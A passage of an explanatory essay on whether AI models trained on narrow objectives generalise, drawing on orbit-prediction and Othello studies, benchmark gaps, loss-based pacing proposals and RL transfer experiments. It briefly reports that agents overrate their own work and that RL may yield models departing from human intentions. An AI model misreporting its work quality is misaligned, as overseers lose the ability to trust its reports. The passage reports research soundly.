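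You need both measures, because a model that answers 1 to everything has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while a model that answers by coin toss has an R-IB of 0 and a perfect D-IB.

The states of planets vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers measured how far apart the transformer's predictions were for different states. It sometimes gave similar predictions for very different states, and it sometimes gave predictions that were far apart for states that were very close.

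### Lily pads and Othello boards

With two or three lily pads, the models did well on the probe, but their scores fell with more pads. With five, the transformer scored 0.483 on R-IB and 0.677 on D-IB, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence while updating a running summary, scored 0.782 and 0.921 after training on the same objective.

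Othello is harder. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The models received only the list of moves, not the board. After training on 20 million games, the transformer gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time.

The researchers also fine-tuned the Othello models on three new questions: which colour has more discs, whether black has more in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. This table compares the pre-trained transformer with one that started from random weights.

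| Othello transformer | R-IB | D-IB | More discs | Top or bottom | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Pre-trained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

Pre-training did not improve results on the probe and may have made them worse. It did greatly improve performance on the new questions for all five kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues tested. They emphasise that probe scores correlate with success on the new questions, but the two rows here move in opposite directions. Learning to predict moves clearly taught the transformer something it could use elsewhere, so the Othello results do not support the strictest version of the first premise, that training builds nothing beyond the target.

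The original training may have taught the models just enough about the board to work out the legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the models often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The probe gave similar evidence. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer was therefore more likely to treat two boards alike when its original training had not required it to tell them apart.

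Other researchers have recovered the whole board from the internal activity of Othello models using a linear probe, which estimates a quantity by taking a weighted sum of that activity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 0.99 for a linear probe that labels each square as mine, theirs or empty. That result came from a different Othello model, but both findings could be true of one network, because a linear probe shows that the information is present, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model relies on it when learning something new.

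A similar gap appears in agents that learn a world model for control. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three designs on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They compared the internal states that each model predicted for a series of actions with the states it formed when it observed the results. Some agents earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of one design, TD-MPC2, that were trained on reward, and planned with its world model alone. Where the world model was accurate, the agent did as well as before. But in versions trained on images of the pendulum and the cart, the world model was poor, and the reward dropped sharply without the parts that had been compensating for its errors.

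### Language models that already know the law

General-purpose language models were trained on many descriptions of Newton's law, so the question is whether they use it without a reminder. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of an orbiting planet at 450 moments. The prompt included a number for ten of the positions, without saying that the numbers were forces, and the models had to supply the rest. Most of their predictions across five solar systems were poor. Symbolic regression recovered simpler formulas from these predictions than from the transformer's, perhaps only because the test was much smaller. All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

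In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha disguised the problem further. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes, ChatGPT had reached a sun-centred model, but with circles instead of ellipses. When Panchekha told it that the answer involved two ellipses, it worked for another 41 minutes and agreed that the data supported this. He ran only one trial, and he thinks he may have made the problem too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

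### How to get Kepler, and how to get Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the original transformer had failed and how to fix it. They began with the 7,000 bins. Neighbouring bins are only about 0.014 AU apart, but the transformer starts with an unrelated list of random numbers, called an embedding, for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

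The trained model that Vafa's group released had learned positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in its embeddings that matched the true coordinate, and the best one they found had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these learned positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clusters. A model with such a poor map cannot reliably work out distances, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have stored a better map in some more complicated form.

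They studied the problem further in small experiments with a point that swings back and forth. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The network can instead take the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because each small error feeds into the next prediction, and the errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise (0.1, for orbits between 0.5 and 2 units in size), the network predicted better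 with continuous coordinates than with tokens at every data size they tried.

The resulting network, which could see 100 past positions, was Keplerian. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's axis lengths and orientation almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the gravitational force with an R² of only about 0.9.

Liu and colleagues then shortened the context window, the stretch of past positions that the model can see, from 100 to 2. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough. If Δt is the time between observations and a is the planet's acceleration, then

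next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last corrects for gravity. Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 around a circle of radius 1, with a = 1 and Δt = 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199), but it arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.04 towards the star, which equals a × Δt².

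A network given only two positions has to compute this correction, which is proportional to the force, but one given 100 positions can trace the ellipse instead. With a window of two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Windows of intermediate length gave results in between.

### Who chose the assumptions?

The Keplerian and Newtonian networks were both trained to predict the next position, and the length of the window determined which of them training produced. The objective still favored the Keplerian network, which predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its being less sensitive to noise. A developer who built both and kept the one with the better score would have discarded the Newtonian network.

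It is less clear that the Newtonian network could do what Newton did. Liu and colleagues showed that it encodes forces, but they did not test whether it could use them on a new problem, as Vafa's transformer failed to do. Liu's problem was also easier, because the star's pull at any given distance was the same in every simulation. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network did not need to infer a mass. Finally, linear probes find only what researchers think to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

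The researchers also knew Newton's law when they chose their assumptions. Smoothness and tolerance of noise are sensible assumptions about almost any physical system, but the researchers chose a window of 2 because Newton's equation needs exactly two positions. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* calls the assumptions general, says they require little knowledge of the law, and adds that without them "it is impossible to learn." The experiments show only that the law did not emerge in the versions the researchers tried without these assumptions.

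An earlier success relied on much stronger assumptions. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of data about the real sun, planets and large moons, then used symbolic regression to extract a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, and the assumption that physics works the same way in every place and direction, which left only the law of force to find. Using earlier ideas doesn't invalidate the result, since Newton also built on them, including Kepler's. But at the frontier of science, nobody knows in advance which assumptions will help.

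Researchers have made only partial progress, even with a good idea of the answer. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) went back to predicting tokens and added other training signals. In one version, the network also had to output each planet's angular momentum, a measure of its orbital motion that stays constant along the orbit. This reduced the average squared error of the predicted orbits from 1.0755 to 0.1437 AU², although the results without this signal varied widely between training runs.

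They had less success with forces. After fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit, they scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain model averaged 0.337. The best of nine versions averaged 0.544, equivalent to always being 57 degrees off. It used positions relative to the star, plus a training signal about how its internal representation of each planet should change over time. Its score comes from a single pre-training run.

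Ziming Liu, the lead author of the Stanford work, does not think the Keplerian result is really a failure. In a commentary, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, he points out that people can predict the path of a ball without knowing any equations, and that several different world models can do equally well on a single task. He suggests giving a model more varied tasks if we want it to learn Newton's physics. Ellipses work for a single planet but fail for chaotic systems, while Newton's laws cover both, so training a network on both would favor Newton's laws. Developers could try this without knowing the law in advance, but Liu offers it as a direction for research and reports no results.

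## Do high benchmark scores predict ability on other work?

If benchmark targets are narrow, a system could get a nearly perfect score on a very hard test and still do badly at other work. GPT-6 Astra seems to be an example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, lists a score of 20.8% for the same model on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up mostly of projects that freelancers had already completed as part of their work.

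### A mathematics test and 240 freelance projects

Mathematicians write the FrontierMath problems for the research group Epoch AI, which keeps most of them unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers. Every problem has a definite answer, often a number, that a program can check. Astra missed about one in 40 problems on Tier 4, the hardest level.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on professional projects. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers, in 23 categories that include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its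 own version. Three people compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, or automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

The researchers first tried marking the work against detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement, on which the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

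An agent can fail a project because of one bad part. When the researchers sorted the reasons for rejection in 2025, they found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had wanted 8 minutes. Suppose a project has eight parts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole project only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). At 90% per part, it will complete the project 43% of the time. An agent can therefore have a low automation rate and still be fairly good at most of the work.

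Astra's two scores show that ability at mathematics does not bring ability at freelance work, but they do not show that Astra is narrower than a human mathematician. The professionals' work sets the standard in all 23 categories, but each project has its own specialist, and no single person produced all of the work. A mathematician who could solve every problem in FrontierMath would probably fail most of the projects in animation, architecture and audio production.

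### How fast the gap is closing

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. The next published leader, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November 2026 table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best result rose from 6 projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

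Some of this rise came from better equipment. For the Fable 5 test, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor for tasks that needed one. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. But the models clearly mattered too, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in the same round with similar equipment, though on a smaller budget.

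A pass mark can also make steady progress look sudden. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues had people compare the agents' work directly on each project. Newer models generally did better than older ones, even though nearly all of the work failed. The automation rate did not reflect this improvement until the work became good enough to sell.

### Science questions and scientific work

Science has a similar gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) argues that most science benchmarks ask about isolated facts and leave out the cycle of forming a hypothesis, testing it and interpreting the result. It tests models in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics at two levels. At the first level, models answer questions about a particular research scenario. At the second, they carry out whole projects, proposing hypotheses, running simulations or experiments, and interpreting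 the results.

The leading models of late 2025 consistently did worse on this evaluation than on general science tests. Making the models larger or letting them reason for longer brought smaller and smaller gains, and the top models from different companies shared the same weaknesses. Performance varied so much between scenarios that the best model for one project was often not the best for another, so a laboratory that chose its model by a general science score could easily choose the wrong one.

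Low scores could also mislead. In some projects, the models showed promise despite doing badly on questions about the scenarios involved. The paper attributes this to guided exploration and luck. This makes sense if a project lets a model try many candidates and check each one, since the model then has less need to know the answer beforehand.

Those models are old, but newer results show why general science tests predict research ability so poorly. The table gives scores that OpenAI published in September 2026. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench Science tests agents on scientific research tasks done on a computer.

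| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 64.6% |

The highest and lowest scores on GPQA Diamond are only 3.4 points apart, but on the research tasks the highest score is three times the lowest. A test no longer distinguishes between models once nearly all of them pass it. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same FrontierMath score, yet Fable 5.1 completes more than twice as much of the research.

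### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the series of games with unstated rules and goals, is designed to avoid the problem by testing how well a system learns. *Schema* (2026) reports that it has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases its score on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the designers took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that needs the same number scores 100% on the level. The penalty for needing more is squared, so a system that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. Later levels count for more in the total. A system that learned the rules of most games can therefore still get a low total if it used too many actions in doing so.

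Scores on this test rose even faster than on the Remote Labor Index. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, the news site The Decoder reported. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, Astra scored 62.7%, and it scored 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the scaffold.

In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup kept its internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Changing the setup affected scores far more than changing the model's reasoning effort. ARC Prize found that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 35.2% in the first setup and 96.7% in the second. Much of its apparent failure to learn therefore came from not remembering earlier work. Bennett's objection to judging software apart from the system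 it runs on applies well to these results.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

For its human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. It describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person beats them all. In the data for the public games, as reposted by traeai, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. A forum user, momom2, called the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below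 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get a striking result.

That objection to the headline at launch is fair, but it does little to weaken Astra's later result. The baseline counts only the people who succeeded, and Astra used fewer moves than they typically did.

Astra needed fewer moves than the human players but cost more per game. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

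It is harder to judge what this means for other work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the test the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says that real tasks involve all four. If so, handling them in the games is not enough for real work, because Astra has nearly perfect scores on the games but fails four out of five freelance projects. ARC Prize now stresses that the games are much tidier than the real world, since each has a fixed goal and always responds to the same action in the same way.

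### Why a score might not carry over

One possible cause is that models have already seen the test, or something very close to it. OpenAI's ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. These flaws were public, so models might have read about them during training. To check for this, OpenAI built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score dropped from 100% to 39.0%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 to 33.5 percentage points, so the old scores correctly predicted which model would do better on new flaws, even though they greatly overestimated how well both would do.

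Leaked answers probably don't explain most of Astra's mathematical ability. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best earlier bound was 240, so no model could have memorised the proof.

Practice on similar material is harder to rule out than leaked answers. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump in score on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder considered specially prepared data and targeted reinforcement learning plausible reasons. Counting actions cannot show whether a model practiced on similar games beforehand, because the count covers only its experience within the game. Such practice would be another example of Goodhart's law, although practice on many different invented games might well teach something general.

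A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests, a criticism Mitchell makes of the field. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) makes the same criticism of data analysis tests, many of which check whether a model can write and run the right calculation. A correct calculation may still not support the scientific claim. For example, a program might correctly compute that people who take a vitamin live longer, but this does not show that the vitamin helps if healthier people are more likely to take vitamins. The paper proposes testing six abilities separately, from describing data to identifying causes and mechanisms.

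The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's pass mark so that the overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human figure of 3.3%, but the match did not hold for two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

In one of these projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that did not match it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which AI judges often cannot do reliably. Anyone who relied on the AI judge's pass rate would have overestimated the newer AI models' ability. But the judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so its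 scores were still useful for comparing them.

Real work may also depend on things that nobody has written down, such as what a client disliked last time. A model without this information can fail however well it generalises. Missing context probably explains little of the gap on the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues got the brief and files from the freelancers who did the work and went back to them when something was missing. They also left out projects that need conversations with a client or work in a team, so we can learn little from their results about the many jobs where finding out what people want is a large part of the work.

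The remaining explanation is a true failure to generalise, which the argument about narrow objectives predicts. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant watching a video or moving around a 3D model. A person who checks proofs carefully would probably know to check a drawing carefully too, even if they weren't good at drawing. But the agents improved when a second agent criticised their work, which suggests that they had some of the ability and did not use it unprompted.

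Poor visual perception only partly explains the models' failures on freelance projects. Astra scored 71.0% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography, a test of reading charts, but Fable 5.2 completed twice as many freelance projects. On ARC-AGI-3, which is designed to measure learning itself, the best model now learns with less practice than most successful human players. The freelance results alone are therefore weak evidence that current models cannot generalise. Many of the failures could come from skills that the models' training covered thinly, and a human specialist would also fail outside their field for this reason.

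### Scores that rise together

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which we would not expect if training built only the ability it aimed at. Epoch AI relies on this for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. That number could not summarise a model well if its scores were unrelated. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* notes that Astra set a record on the index and made a small gain on a set of open mathematical problems.

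The companies' own tables show the same pattern. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 on all eleven tests for which Anthropic gives both models' scores, which range from coding and finding information online to controlling simulated robots. Astra beat Sol on every capability test for which OpenAI lists both. Companies choose which results to publish, so the tables may leave out tests on which a new model did worse. But the Remote Labor Index is hard to dismiss in this way, because its creators keep 230 of the 240 projects private and success across such varied work is difficult to get by practising for one kind of test.

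The gains differ greatly in size, however. Astra scored 42 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench Science but only 0.4 points higher on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored 7.8%, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Astra scored 99.9%, yet all three were within 2.2 points of one another on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, and Opus 5 scored highest. A general ability could explain why most scores go up, but something more specific has to explain why the gains differ so much.

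A developer with enough money could also make benchmark scores rise together by training a model separately on coding, chart reading, office work and robot control, even if no skill helped with any other. The correlation still counts against the idea that models are good only at one or two things. To find out whether one ability improves another, researchers have to train a model on one task and measure the effect on the rest.

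The cause matters less to someone who only wants to predict what a model can do. ADeLe, an evaluation method from 2026, addresses Mitchell's criticism for this practical purpose. It rates how much of each ability a task demands, and estimates how much of each ability a model has from its past successes and failures. Comparing the two predicts how the model will do on tasks it has never tried. Suppose a model can usually handle mathematical reasoning up to level 4 but visual work only up to level 2. Its average on a mostly mathematical test will be high, but its ability profile will correctly predict that it fails on an architectural drawing that demands level 4 visual work.

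According to ADeLe, then, a single score can mislead, but test results can still help predict performance on other work. The choice of demands matters. One common measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes a person. This works fairly well for coding but not for the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

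## When does training on a narrow task spread to other tasks?

Language models are evidence that training on a narrow task can build abilities beyond that task. Pre-training has a single objective, predicting the next piece of text, yet it is the basis of systems that translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

### One objective, many kinds of text

The objective is narrow because it is one number, but improving that number requires different abilities for different texts. Predicting what comes after "17 × 24 =" requires multiplication. Predicting the next part of a computer program requires keeping track of what the variables hold, and predicting a French translation that follows its English original requires some knowledge of both languages. A model that is trained on all of these texts and has limited room for separate tricks does better if it learns procedures that work on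 many documents.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts this process at the centre of modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the field's many other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He adds that a predictor is equivalent to a compressor, a program that stores data in less space.

The usual measure of prediction is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You let the model read the first three words and note what probability it gave "chocolate" as the fourth. You do the same for each of the other words, then take the average of the negative natural logarithms:

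loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 1/4, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079. Their average, the loss, is 1.386, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

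The same probabilities determine how far the sentence can be compressed. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, a word with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, so these three words need 2, 1 and 3 bits. A model that gave "chocolate" a higher probability would have needed fewer. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to store text in as few bits as possible, which it does by finding regularities.

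Some of what a model learns in this way extends beyond text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reports that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is so large that Chinchilla would be useless as a practical compressor. They still show that training on text produced a predictor that could adapt to images and sound.

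But the transformer that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law was also trained to predict the next token, as language models are. So it matters whether "narrow" describes the objective or the data. Data are narrow if the examples come from a small range of situations. Both kinds of model have a narrow objective, but language models are trained on extremely broad data and the orbit model was trained on narrow data. They also differ in size and in much else, so the comparison cannot prove that the data made the difference. It does show that a system trained on a narrow objective can still have broad abilities.

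### Can prediction loss measure general ability?

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pre-training loss and proposed using it to slow down AI development. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal makes sense only if success at predicting text is a good guide to what a model can do in general.

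*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That is a small change in prediction for such a large change in ability, but the average obscures how well models predict the difficult tokens, because most tokens in a program are easy to guess and difficult ones are rare.

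Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the research group METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The first rate raises the probability of the correct token by about 2% a year, and the second raises it by about 17%.

If loss on private code tracks ability at mathematics and other subjects, that is evidence against the first premise. But the link is easier to see in hindsight than to predict. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved greatly in those years, so he concludes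 that nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from what it did after pre-training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. The first of three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit is that it doesn't reflect the effects of RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

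Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by leaving some code out of pre-training and teaching it later. This would cost almost nothing. It is Goodhart's law with the incentive reversed, since developers under a limit would want a bad score. The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

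Companies also differ in how they split text into tokens and in what they test on, which makes their figures harder to compare. Mowshowitz notes that a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected even OpenAI's own figures. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the recent acceleration was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI's set of test code is small.

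*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much of models' improvement their loss doesn't reflect. Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). So if the best models gain ten points in a year, models that predict text no better than before gain about five. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading companies' closed models.

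Kaplan's figures weaken the case for using loss as a measure, but they do little to support the first premise. Sutskever, for example, blamed narrowness on RL rather than pre-training, yet OpenAI's RL-trained reasoning models scored much higher on a broad index at the same loss. But developers may have trained on tasks like those in the index, so we need a controlled experiment to show whether training on one task helps with others.

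### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents on one of five text-based environments at a time, then tested each agent on all five. The agents were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. In WebShop, an agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid.

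The table shows the average scores of the larger model. Each row is a separate agent.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
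| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

Training raised the larger model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment it trained on and 3.44 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.32 points, respectively. The first premise is therefore wrong if it means that nothing carries over, since 15 of the larger model's 20 scores in unfamiliar environments went up. It holds up well if it means that little carries over, because the larger model's average gain in the other environments was about a twelfth of its gain in the one it trained on.

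Models generalised much better to new cases of a familiar task. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on the easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Anyone who tested only within WebShop would have concluded that RL generalises extremely well.

The best transfer between environments was from SearchQA to WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the score from 28.59 to 47.07. A plausible cause is that the training taught the model to search for key details. The original model tended to paste a customer's whole request into WebShop's search bar, and then had trouble picking out what mattered from the results. An agent trained on ALFWorld did not show the same habit. When its first attempt at a SearchQA question failed, it repeated nearly the same search again and again.

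The worst result came after training on BabyAI, when the agent's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list. If so, the list was a shortcut like the grass behind the cows, reliable in training and absent later. But the same agent improved slightly on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also lack such a list, so this cannot be the full explanation.

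### Which environments preserve ability elsewhere?

A developer who doesn't know what a model will face in use might still choose training tasks that do little harm. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, looked for the features of such tasks. Their first results were less encouraging than Xi's. As training went on, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unfamiliar ones.

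The Meta group used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The researchers trained the model on one environment for 150 steps, tested it on the other three, and repeated each experiment three times.

Training on Sokoban or SciWorld best preserved ability on other tasks, followed by WebShop and then ALFWorld. The group attributes this to two properties of the training tasks. State information richness is how much the agent has to take in at each step. ALFWorld scored 1,572 on this, while the others scored between 2,851 and 3,114. Planning complexity is how hard it is to work out a long sequence of actions that reaches the goal. WebShop was rich in information but scored lowest on planning complexity.

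Realism and resemblance to the target task mattered less. Training on Sokoban's bare grid led to better results on SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms.

Four environments are too few to establish a pattern with two explanatory factors, so the researchers also changed one of the factors directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent saw, without changing the task. This consistently improved results in other environments. One likely reason is that an agent that has to find the relevant detail among distractions cannot rely on it always being in the same place.

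Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped greatly to preserve its ability on other tasks, though it did not always raise its score on the training task. A developer who looked only at that score could easily have turned the reasoning off to save money.

Training in one domain can bring larger gains than Xi and colleagues found. In work on Qwen-AgentWorld, training on data from computer terminals alone improved performance in three other domains by 5 to 12 points. Terminal data is narrow in that everything happens through typed commands, but people use those commands to manage files, run programs and repair faults, so the situations vary widely. The size of these gains can't be compared directly with Xi's because the tests were different.

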